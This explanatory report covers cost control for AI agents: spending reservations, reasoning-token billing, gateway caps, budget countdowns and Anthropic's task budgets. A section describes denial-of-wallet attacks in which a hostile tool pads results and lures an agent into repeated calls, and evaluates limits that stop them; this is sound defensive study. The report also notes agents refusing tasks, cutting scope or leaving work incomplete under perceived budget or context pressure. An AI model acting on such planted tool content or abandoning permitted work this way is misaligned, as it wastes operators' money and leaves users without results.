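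A smaller experiment used 24 tasks on writing messages in a crisis. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens (p = 0.005), with no significant difference in quality. One agent without these limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it.

Ye and Tan also gave 50 logic puzzles to a model in three modes. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with low effort and 60 seconds, and 86% with medium effort and 90 seconds. They present this as a trade-off between quality and resources. But 26%, 14% and 10% of the runs timed out, respectively. If those runs were counted as failures, the model solved 95%, 88% and 96% of the puzzles it finished, so the time limits seem to explain most of the difference.

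### The price of caution

A safe estimate has to be high. Khan's library counts each byte in the request as one input token, which is usually far too many because English text has roughly four bytes per token. For Anthropic's models it doubles this estimate, because requests with complicated tool descriptions used up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the undoubled estimate. The library then adds the maximum permitted response length, which few responses reach.

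Khan puts the resulting reservations at four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of very high estimates raises the average. An adaptive version of the estimate lowered the median to 2.1.

The excess reservation returns to the balance after each call, so it matters mainly when a budget is small or nearly used up, or when many calls run at once. In the Rig test, a single agent had a budget of five cents for 40 tasks, and the library reserved 5.6 times the actual cost. It served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents, which left about a fifth of the budget unused. Companies that prepay also have to keep more money in their accounts. In Khan's example, 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each cost $500 but require reservations of $3,000.

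The library can reduce the excess by requesting an exact count of the input tokens from the provider before each call. This brings reservations down to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but each count takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds, or about one and a half to three minutes over a run of 100 calls. The length of the response is unknown before the call, so a generous output limit would still make the reservation much higher than the cost.

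Refusing a call can also waste the money already spent on an unfinished task. TokenOps therefore switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and instructs the agent to answer from the information it has. It halts the run only if these steps don't keep it within budget.

Microsoft reports that, in 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, and that the number of runs finishing within the budget rose from 18 to 26. TokenOps has ten rules, including the switch to a cheaper model, and the figures don't show how much reservation contributed or whether the agents' answers were as good as before. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap doesn't check whether an answer is right.

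### Do hidden reasoning tokens escape the cap?

Reservation works only if the provider never bills for more tokens than the output limit allows. Khan says providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that this limit doesn't cover, and therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee. For those models, Khan advises operators to rely mainly on the providers' effort and thinking-budget settings.

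OpenAI's *Reasoning models* confirms that users can't see hidden reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. The current documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic contradicts the claim that these tokens escape the limit. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes max_tokens as "a hard cap on total output for the request", thinking and text combined, and states that Claude never generates past it. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* gives the same rule for the Claude models AWS offers. OpenAI's equivalent, max_output_tokens, covers reasoning and final output together, according to a passage from OpenAI's guide that a user quotes in the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*.

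The settings' names may have caused some confusion. Atty explains in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?* that before OpenAI's first reasoning models, max_tokens described both the tokens a model generated and those the user received. Hidden reasoning made the two numbers differ, so OpenAI introduced max_completion_tokens to avoid breaking programs that assumed they were equal.

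A bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, describes a case in which the user had switched reasoning off and set a limit of 100 tokens. The model still reasoned, but it stopped at the limit, having used all 100 tokens on reasoning.

Khan's warning may still apply elsewhere. Kraishan found in an experiment that some companies hosting open-weight models ignore a requested limit on reasoning, although that setting is different from the limit on the whole response. An operator can test a host by sending a hard question with a low output limit and checking how many output tokens the host bills for.

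The settings that Khan recommends are weaker controls than the output limit. An effort setting doesn't cap reasoning, and AWS's *Extended thinking* describes the older thinking budget as a target that the model may miss. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets a thinking budget, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. For these providers, an operator should base the reservation on the output limit and use effort to make expensive responses less common.

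Reservations for reasoning models are large, though. *Task budgets*, from Anthropic, recommends an output limit of at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort levels. At $15 per million tokens, each call reserves 96 cents for output, about 13 times the 7.5 cents that a 5,000-token response costs. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such workloads. An output limit alone can't replace reservations, because it caps only a single call and an agent may send hundreds.

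### Spending that the counter misses

A cap depends on complete usage figures, and client software does not always receive them. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of an outdated client library reported a call with 1,107 input tokens, 1,193 visible output tokens and a total of 4,598. The user believed the other 2,298 were reasoning tokens. A counter would miss them if it added up input and visible output instead of reading the total. Usage figures may also be incomplete when a user cancels a response partway through, because the final report may never arrive.

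Khan simulated providers that underreport costs. When they reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs exceeded the budget, and the average overshoot across all runs was 14% of the budget. When they reported a fifth, every run exceeded the budget, by an average of 138%. Checking the provider's real billing data every three calls reduced that 138% to 23%, but the library doesn't include such a check. An operator could also skip the refunds in step 4 and count every reservation as spent. The cap would then no longer depend on usage reports, but the budget would run out much sooner.

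*Agent Iteration Budgets* explains that LiteLLM's gateway can cap both the number of model calls and the spending in a session. Microsoft's argument that such gateways can't control a run because they receive only separate requests is therefore too strong. The gateway does need a session identifier with each request to group the calls. An administrator can make it reject an agent's calls that lack one. Otherwise, those calls don't count towards any session's cap. A harness that creates a new identifier for every subagent would give each of them a full budget.

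LiteLLM's session cap counts the cost of each call after the call is made, so a session can exceed its budget. In its sample error message, a session with a $5.00 budget has spent $5.0032. The counters also expire after an hour by default, so an agent that runs overnight may receive a new allowance several times. Operators of long runs need to set the expiry time to at least the length of the longest run they expect.

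Docker checks its budgets between steps, so the step in progress can take a run over budget. A restart also resets the counters. Docker's program can pass work to an outside harness, such as another company's coding agent, but its budget controls do not cover that work. An operator who uses an outside harness needs a second cap, either in that harness or at a gateway that both programs use.

Docker's time limit, max_time, may also be misleading because it measures working time, which is the total time agents spend on their steps, excluding time spent waiting for the user. A session with a 15-minute limit can therefore stay open all day. Four subagents working in parallel for five minutes would use 20 minutes of the budget, if Docker adds up their steps as it describes. The limit also doesn't interrupt a running tool, so a command that hangs can continue long past the limit.

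## Attacks that run up an agent's bill

Spending limits also protect an operator from people who want the agent to overspend. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone makes a pay-per-use service do unnecessary work at its operator's expense. The attacker may be a user who sends costly requests, a thief with a stolen access key, or whoever controls a website or tool the agent reads from. The name is a play on denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until other people can't use it.

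OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* classes denial of wallet as one form of a broader risk, in which an application lets people run a model without adequate limits. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, ranked this broader risk tenth in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of each ranking comes from a vote by practitioners and the rest from a set of 6,639 incidents. The rise therefore mainly reflects greater worry among practitioners and is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

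### One tool result, many charges

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study attacks by someone who controls a remote tool that the agent already uses. The attacker needs no password or access to the operator's computers. When the agent calls the tool for an ordinary task, the tool returns a plausible result with a lot of padding and a reason to make another call. The harness adds this result to the conversation like any other and sends it to the model again at every later step. They call this retained content "persistent billable state" because the provider charges for it each time.

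If a tool returns 1,000 tokens after the first of 30 model calls, the provider bills those tokens 29 times, because each later call resends them. If every call but the last adds another 1,000 tokens, the run processes 435,000 tokens of tool results, although no single request contains more than 29,000 of them. Any long run becomes expensive in this way, but in an attack, the attacker influences both the size of the results and the number of steps.

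A limit applied to each request separately can easily miss an attack whose cost builds up over many requests. SC Media, a security news site, quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 list in which the cost of a step rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by step 100, but each request stays within its limit. If the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25, and a dozen such sessions cost $300.

The total cost of an attack session can look normal if the session is short. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with legitimate sessions that also took four steps and four tool calls, the attacks cost between 12% less and 31% more. The large differences appeared in longer sessions. Among those with a listed price, 69 attacks cost 82 cents on average and up to $3.40, while nine legitimate sessions cost at most 2.5 cents. The researchers capped session length, so an attack on an agent with no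 limits could cost more.

Their most striking figure comes from a session in which the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio is less useful because the sessions began with a prompt of only 2 to 10 tokens, which makes almost any later input look enormous by comparison. One legitimate GPT-4o session, for example, reached a ratio of 209.

Caching doesn't reliably solve the problem. In 20 sessions with each provider, caching halved the cost at Mistral but saved less than 1% at Groq, which reported hardly any input as cached.

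The model may also stop by itself, but an operator can't count on that. In 11 runs of one attack on Llama 3.3 70B, at least half ended with no repeated input, but another processed 2,437 times its first input. The tests cover six model families, some from 2024, so newer models may stop more or less often.

### Keeping the facts without the padding

Deleting old tool results is an obvious defence, but an agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping earlier results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries. Software wrote the summaries using fixed rules, so they required no extra model calls.

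On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents at each of the two providers completed two when the harness deleted those results. When the harness summarised the results instead, they completed 10 at one provider and 11 at the other, about as many as with the full history. On a second set of tasks, whose tool results repeated the relevant facts and added filler, keeping the full history cost 21% more than summarising at one provider and 30% more at the other.

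These tasks suited the method because each step in the first set returned one distinct record that the agent would need. Fixed rules would work less well on a long error log, where the useful line could be anywhere. The sums were also only about a hundredth of a cent per task, because the sessions were short.

Summaries reduce the cost of each step but don't limit the number of steps or the length of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four kinds of limit, which the harness checks before each model call. They tested three settings.

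| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in input from one turn to the next | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first input | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
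| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

### The growth monitor

The limit on growth is the least familiar of these. At each turn, the harness subtracts the previous turn's input from the current one. It stops the run if the increase is above a fixed number of tokens. It also stops the run if the increase is large compared with the first input, provided that it exceeds 2,000 tokens. With p₁ for the first input and Δp for the increase, the moderate setting stops a run when

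Δp > 10,000, or Δp > 3 × p₁ and Δp > 2,000

If an agent's input starts at 1,000 tokens and then jumps to 4,500, the increase is 3,500 tokens. That is under 10,000 but 3.5 times the first input, so the harness stops the run. An agent that started with 5,000 tokens could grow by the same 3,500 and continue. The 2,000-token minimum prevents alarms when a run begins with a very short prompt and adds a few hundred tokens.

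Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three settings, and the limits ended every one. To find out which limit was stopping the attacks, they took one attack of each of six types and removed the limits one at a time. In five of the six, the full set of limits at the moderate setting stopped the session after it had cost 0.8 to 2.4 cents. Without the growth monitor, the sessions cost 10 to 15 cents before another limit stopped them. Removing any of the other limits changed nothing, because the growth monitor had always acted first.

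The sixth attack spread its requests over several tools and cost 12.8 cents with or without the monitor. This exceeded the 10-cent spending limit, which counts a call's cost only after the call ends. Reserving money for each call before it starts would have prevented the overshoot.

The other limits matter against an attacker who knows the thresholds and keeps growth below them. In seven sequences built to test this, the full set of limits stopped every session by the time it had spent 10.5 cents. These sequences were also recorded or constructed beforehand, so they couldn't react to a defence. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the other two failed because their requests were too large for the provider to accept.

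A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, a much simpler rule, also stopped all six types of attack, but later. By then the sessions had cost 26% of what they would have with no defence, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth monitor. If an undefended session costs about a dollar, that difference is about 20 cents, and an operator may prefer the rule that is easier to understand.

### Legitimate runs that the limits stopped

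Limits this tight can easily interrupt legitimate work. The table shows how often each limit did so at the moderate setting or in the variants that Zhang and colleagues tried next.

| Limit | Legitimate runs stopped |
|---|---|
| Growth monitor | 2 of 1,050 |
| Fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens | 0 of 1,050 |
| Five consecutive turns with tool calls | 60 of 60 |
| Consecutive-turn limit that depends on growth | 0 of 60 |
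| Spending limit of $0.10 | 7 of 60, and 9 of 24 in a later test |
| Spending limit that rises with progress | 0 of 24 |

The first two results look excellent, but the 1,050 runs averaged only about three turns. Both false alarms came from runs with a very small first input, and treating every first input as at least 768 tokens would have prevented them. Coding agents would fare worse, because the 16,600 tokens that Claude Code sends with every step are twice the strict limit per turn and leave little room under the moderate one. Opening one long file could also set off the growth monitor. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to set their own thresholds instead of copying the experimental ones.

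The limit of five consecutive turns stopped all 60 longer workflows at the sixth turn, because each needed 8 to 12 steps. A revised version enforces this limit only when the retained history is growing suspiciously. It interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still ended all 41 recorded attacks. However, the researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the revision, so the lack of interruptions is weaker evidence than it would be on new workflows.

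The spending limit then became the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed 10-cent budget with one that rises to 13 cents after seven of ten milestones and to 16 cents after all ten. The harness checks the milestones itself, because a malicious tool could return false progress reports and the model could repeat them. They compared the two budgets on 24 tasks using Mistral Small 4, with the other limits switched off.

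| | Fixed budget | Budget that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Runs stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Mean cost per run | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Cost per completed task | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

The last row follows from the others. The tighter budget cost more per result because it stopped nine runs that still had to be paid for.

The budget that checked progress was also larger, so this comparison can't show whether checking progress helped. The researchers did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents, which might have let just as many tasks finish. Checking progress should prevent an attacker who keeps an agent busy without advancing its task from spending more than the first 10 cents, but the experiment included no attacks. Ten cents was also very close to what the tasks normally cost. With the fixed budget, agents completed 4 of 12 tasks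 when that budget was tested first and 9 of 12 when it was tested second, probably because more of their input was cached by then. Many jobs, such as open-ended research, also have no milestones that software can check.

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71 contained code that looked like any of the four kinds of limit, and none had all four. This is weak evidence that agents are unprotected, because the search covered the tools' side of the connection. The researchers themselves argue that the limits belong in the harness, where step limits and timeouts are common.

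### Forcepoint's simulation

In September 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a demonstration of a similar attack. According to SC Media, a research agent reads a poisoned source that keeps offering more "related topics" to investigate. An agent with no limits made 500 tool calls and spent $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on levels of follow-up, and a circuit breaker (software that ends a run when it detects an abnormal pattern). It made one call and spent $0.02.

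These figures are illustrative. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who ran the demonstration, told SC Media that the limit of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call were chosen for the demonstration. The $10 total is the product of the two. The tool lookup was also simulated, and Forcepoint had not yet seen this attack in the real world. Singh expects an agent without a limit to spend far more, because one poisoned result can lead to several further calls.

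The $0.02 figure reflects how early the protected agent stopped, but doesn't measure whether its output was useful. A research assistant that stops after one lookup has probably not answered its user's question.

TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* reports Forcepoint's warning that costs can grow out of control without any attacker, through a badly configured automation or a very long session. The accidental loops in Khan's catalogue support this. The same limits apply to accidental and malicious loops, so an operator doesn't have to work out which kind a loop is before ending it.

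### Does a cap turn a cost attack into a denial of service?

A session budget stops the cost from growing, but Zhang and colleagues say that hostile content can use up the budget before the agent finishes its task. In their replays, a stopped session counts as a success, although the user's task stops with it.

An attacker gains more by exhausting a company-wide budget, which can shut out everyone, than a session budget, which stops only one user's task. Suppose an account has a monthly limit of $1,000 and no other cap. Attacks that cost $3.40 each would exhaust it after about 294 sessions. With a cap of 10 cents per session, the attacker would need about 10,000 sessions, which gives the operator much more time to notice.

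Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security says in a ReversingLabs article that one request to an agent can start hundreds of operations, which may exhaust a shared budget and degrade the service for other users. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, along with limits on steps, tool calls, running time and simultaneous work. Zhang and colleagues would apply limits at every level, from the provider down to the user, with the tightest one taking precedence, so a user could lower a limit set higher up but not raise it.

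A softer stop can also save part of the task. OWASP's 2025 guidance recommends that a system under heavy load keep some functions running instead of failing completely. TokenOps's instruction to answer from the information at hand has a similar effect for a single run. It works less well under attack, because much of that information may be the attacker's padding. Summarising tool results as they arrive would leave more of the budget for the real task. Zhang and colleagues tested summaries and limits in separate experiments, so it is unclear how often an agent under attack would finish its work with both.

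None of these measures removes the hostile tool. If a user retries the task, the agent may call the same tool and run out of money again, and so may any other agent that uses it. Per-user budgets don't prevent this. The operator has to find the tool and disconnect it, which is much easier if spending records break down costs by tool as well as by user and access key. Singh recommends keeping such records, but warns that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work.

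## Showing an agent how much budget remains

A spending limit can end a run shortly before the agent would have finished. In the experiments on cost attacks, a fixed budget of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 legitimate tasks. An agent that can see its remaining budget could save its last calls for the answer, or change its approach while enough budget remains. In Budget Tracker, a research system from 2025, the harness adds a running count to the conversation. In Anthropic's task budgets, launched in 2026, Anthropic's servers insert a countdown.

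### Budget Tracker

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested web-search agents with two tools. One searches the web and returns titles, short extracts and addresses, and the other fetches the full text of a page. Each tool has its own enforced cap. Every query or address counts as one unit, even if the agent sends several at once. The run ends when the agent uses up either cap or gives an answer.

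After each tool result, the tracker adds a line with the units used and remaining for each tool. It also gives the agent spending advice at the start of the run:

| Budget left | Searches | Pages to open |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 |
| 10% to 30% | 1 narrow query | At most 1 |
| Under 10% | One search or one page in total, and only if essential | |

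The tracker combines a count with instructions for using it. Liu and colleagues don't report testing the count alone, so it's unclear from their results which part helps.

### A cap of 10 against a cap of 100

The main benchmark was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The table shows averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Costs include tokens and a flat 0.1 cents for each search or page, and the last column is the cost divided by the accuracy.

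| Agent | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages | Cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracked agent with a cap of 10 was as accurate as the untracked agent with a cap of 100, but made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. That saving came from the lower cap. When both agents had a cap of 10, the tracked one cost 31% more, because it made slightly more searches and opened nearly twice as many pages. It was also 2.5 points more accurate, so its cost per correct answer was about the same.

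That advantage is uncertain because the results for caps of 10 and 30 have no error bars. In a comparison with a cap of 100, averaged over three runs, accuracy was 12.6% ± 1.2 without the tracker and 14.6% ± 1.2 with it, so the ranges overlap. If results at the lower caps varied as much, the differences there (10.3% versus 10.5%, and 12.6% versus 12.8%) are too small to be meaningful.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. Liu and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks with a cap of 100, and accuracy was higher with the tracker in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. If the tracker had no effect, nine gains would happen by chance about once in 512 tries. A chance result is somewhat more likely than that because the models answered the same questions.

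The untracked agent gained little from a higher cap because it rarely reached one. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit a search cap of 30 on 9.2% of the questions, a cap of 50 on 0.8% and a cap of 100 on none. It never reached any of these caps on pages. It usually stopped after about 14 searches because it had a plausible answer or was stuck.

Some of the improvement at higher caps is probably chance. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.4% when the cap went from 30 to 50, but the change could directly affect only the 9.2% of questions on which the agent had reached the lower cap. The extra searches would explain the whole rise only if they turned one in five of those answers from wrong to right, and the agent solved only about one in eight questions overall.

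Even a cap that agents often reach may lower accuracy only slightly if further searches rarely help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.0% with a cap of 30, which it reached on 43% of the questions, and 10.0% with a cap of 100, which it reached on 2.6%.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, raising the cap from 10 to 100 improved the score of the agent with a budget count by 1.8 points and that of the agent without one by 2.3. Over this range, the results don't support their argument that agents without a count hit a ceiling because they don't know they have searches left, while agents with one continue to improve as the cap grows.

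### Tasks that run into the cap

The tracker affected coding agents much more, because they did run into their caps. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, with a single cap covering all tool calls.

| Agent | Cap | Problems solved | Calls used | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ |
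| Without tracker | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4¢ |
| Without tracker | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ |
| With tracker | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ |
| With tracker | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ |

With a cap of 50 calls, the tracked agent solved 93 more of the 500 problems than the untracked one (about 19 points), with nearly the same number of calls and at nearly the same cost. Sampling error on 500 problems is about two points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tracked agent probably submitted its fix when it had a few calls left, whereas the harness stopped the untracked agent mid-task. With a cap of 70, the gain shrank to 7 points and the tracked agent cost 8% more.

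Liu and colleagues did not test the simpler alternative of stating the cap once at the start. A coding agent can count its own calls from the conversation, so this might achieve some of the same gain.

On 114 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average success from 47.8% to 55.5% with a cap of 10 calls. With caps of 30 and 50, the agent with the tracker used fewer than seven calls on average, but it solved 28.9% of tasks in all four attempts with the cap of 30 and 36.0% with the cap of 50. Either this measure is very noisy on 114 tasks, or displaying a larger number changes how an agent works even when it doesn't need the extra calls.

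### BATS

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which uses the count when it plans searches and checks answers. It works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question. It uses broad clues, such as a person's profession, to find candidates, and saves narrow details for checking them.
2. It writes a checklist of steps, with branches for alternative approaches. It records which steps succeeded or failed and what each one cost, and revises the plan as the budget shrinks.
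3. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step compares it with every clue. If all the clues fit, BATS accepts the answer. If some remain unconfirmed, the approach looks promising and the budget allows more work, the agent continues. If a clue contradicts the answer, or too little budget remains to repair the plan, the agent abandons the approach.
4. After accepting an answer or abandoning an approach, BATS replaces the history with a summary and starts a new attempt with the remaining budget.
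5. When either tool reaches its cap, a judge model picks the best of the accepted answers.

The table compares the tracker alone with BATS, both capped at 100 calls per tool. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and HLE-Search contains 200 expert-level questions that require searching.

| Model | BrowseComp, tracker / BATS | BrowseComp-ZH, tracker / BATS | HLE-Search, tracker / BATS |
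|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6% / 24.6% | 32.9% / 46.0% | 21.8% / 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% / 14.3% | 28.7% / 34.3% | 17.3% / 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% / 19.1% | 31.1% / 41.5% | 23.0% / 29.0% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the plain agent scored 12.6%, and the tracker added 2.0 points. Planning and verification added another 4.1 points in a version that stopped at the first accepted answer. Using the rest of the budget for further attempts added 5.9.

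Most of the improvement therefore came from doing more work. BATS made 87 searches and opened 14 pages per question. It cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the plain agent with the same cap. Each correct answer cost about $4.50, compared with 79 cents for the plain agent.

A fairer comparison is with an agent that spends a similar amount on several independent attempts and takes the most common answer. BATS outperformed this approach on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stops early reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while repeated attempts cost more than 50 cents for a similar score. Liu and colleagues did not test the same planning and verification without the budget count, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from showing the agent its budget.

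### Tests by other teams

Most of these results come from 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken, and independent tests have mainly used small models. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested BATS on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and a budget of five searches. BATS had the lowest average accuracy of six methods on every model, between 20% and 26%. Four of the other methods used models trained to search, but BATS also scored lower than Search-o1, which involves no such training. The study did not run the BATS agent without its budget count, so its long instructions may have caused the low accuracy.

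Sun and colleagues then trained the models to manage a budget. For the first 100 of 500 training updates, the model received a count at every step while its budget fell from five searches to one. After that, it received only the total at the start. The reward for a correct answer grew with the share of the budget unused. On a set of multi-step questions, restoring the count did not improve the trained model's performance, and an untrained model with the count performed poorly. Small models may therefore need training before a count helps them, and may not need the count afterwards.

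Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test of the count itself in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave open-weight models eight actions to answer each question and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. All the agents in the table could answer from memory. Those in the last column were also told the budget, shown a counter and warned that unanswered questions counted as wrong.

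| Model | Success without budget information | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.7% | 58.1% |

The information helped all four models, though the warning may account for part of the gain. But the three smaller ones treated the budget as a deadline. When the search tool always failed, they gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, the smaller models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls to the broken tool, but did not succeed more often. Adding a price for each call did not change this. Qwen3-32B usually answered earlier, around the sixth action, but it also made 46% more calls with the doubled budget for no benefit.

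An operator who displays a generous budget may therefore pay for all of it. A count shows how much budget is left but not how much the task still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often estimate that need badly.

Newer and larger models can also run out of budget even when told their budget, as happened in 21 runs in the test by Sonthalia and colleagues. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same stated budget but no enforced stop, some agents produced much better solutions. For most agents, though, the budget was not the main reason for poor results.

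### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic launched task budgets with Claude Opus 4.7 to help the model prioritise its work in long runs. In November 2026 they were still in beta and available for most recent Claude models, but not in Claude Code.

A developer sets a total token budget in the request. Anthropic's servers then add a marker to the conversation showing how many tokens remain, and update it as Claude thinks, calls tools and reads the results. Only the model receives this countdown, so the developer has to add up the usage separately to work out the remaining budget.

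The budget covers all reasoning, tool calls, tool results and visible text in Claude's response to one user message. Each counts only once, however often the harness resends it. In Anthropic's example, Claude checks a code repository for security problems over three requests, with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

| Request | New tokens that count | Used by this request | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
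| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool results, 4,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool results, 6,000 for the final report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The run uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. That count is a sensible measure of the agent's work but a poor measure of its cost. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step, a 50-step run would use about 100,000 tokens of a task budget, while the provider would process 2.7 million input tokens.

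A new user message that contains no tool results starts a new budget. If Claude runs out of budget and stops, the user can reply "Continue" to give it a new one, although earlier history still counts against the new budget while that history remains in the conversation. A harness that sends such messages automatically could keep renewing the budget.

Anthropic's minimum task budget is 20,000 tokens, and a request with a lower figure returns an error. At 2,000 tokens per step, the minimum covers about ten steps, so a task budget is of little use for short jobs.

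Changing the budget during a run can also be expensive. The budget is part of the prompt, so changing it means the prompt no longer matches the text the provider has cached. Anthropic therefore advises developers to set the budget once and let its servers track the countdown. A harness that changed the budget at every step could lose most of the saving from caching.

When a harness summarises its own history, Anthropic's servers can no longer count the tokens it has removed. The developer can then specify how much budget remains. If the removed messages used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, 83,000 tokens remain.

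### An advisory budget and a cap on each response

Anthropic calls the task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it if stopping partway through an action would do more harm than finishing, as it might when Claude has edited only half of a set of interdependent files. The budget therefore can't guarantee a maximum cost.

For a hard limit, Anthropic recommends combining the budget with max_tokens, which caps each response but not the whole run. In one of Anthropic's code examples, the task budget is 64,000 tokens and max_tokens is 128,000, so a single response could use twice the budget without reaching the enforced limit. Over 50 requests, the agent could generate 6.4 million output tokens, which would cost $96 at $15 per million.

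The max_tokens setting doesn't limit the input either, so Anthropic's advice isn't enough to put a firm cap on total cost. An operator who needs one must also limit steps or spending in the harness or at a gateway.

Developers can also use the effort setting, which has five levels from low to max, to adjust how much work Claude does. At lower levels, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude reasons less, makes fewer tool calls and combines more operations into each call. The setting mainly affects how thoroughly Claude works at each step, while a task budget applies to the total for the run.

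Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, omit a check or stop early at the low effort setting. The max setting often brings only a small improvement for a higher cost. Changing the general effort setting between requests can invalidate cached input, though several recent models let developers change effort for individual messages without invalidating the cache.

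### Finishing too early

Neither the documentation nor the launch announcement gives measurements of how the countdown affects cost, success or the number of unfinished tasks, and there seem to be no independent tests. Budget Tracker's strong results on coding tasks make a benefit plausible, but they may not carry over because Budget Tracker counts tool calls, includes advice on how to use the budget and operates under an enforced cap.

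Anthropic warned in its June 2026 documentation that a countdown can make an agent give up. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop with a partial result.

A mistake in the harness can have the same effect. If the harness itself reduces the remaining budget but still sends the full history, the servers count the same tokens again. In the security example, Claude would begin the third request with roughly 76,000 tokens on its countdown instead of 88,000, and the error would grow with each step. Anthropic says this makes Claude finish earlier than it needs to.

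Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported similar behaviour before task budgets existed. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) described "context anxiety", in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when plenty of room remained. Cognition found that enabling a 1-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens helped. The agent then worked normally under a limit it wasn't shown, which is the opposite of Budget Tracker's approach. Cognition gave no figures for how often the problem occurred.

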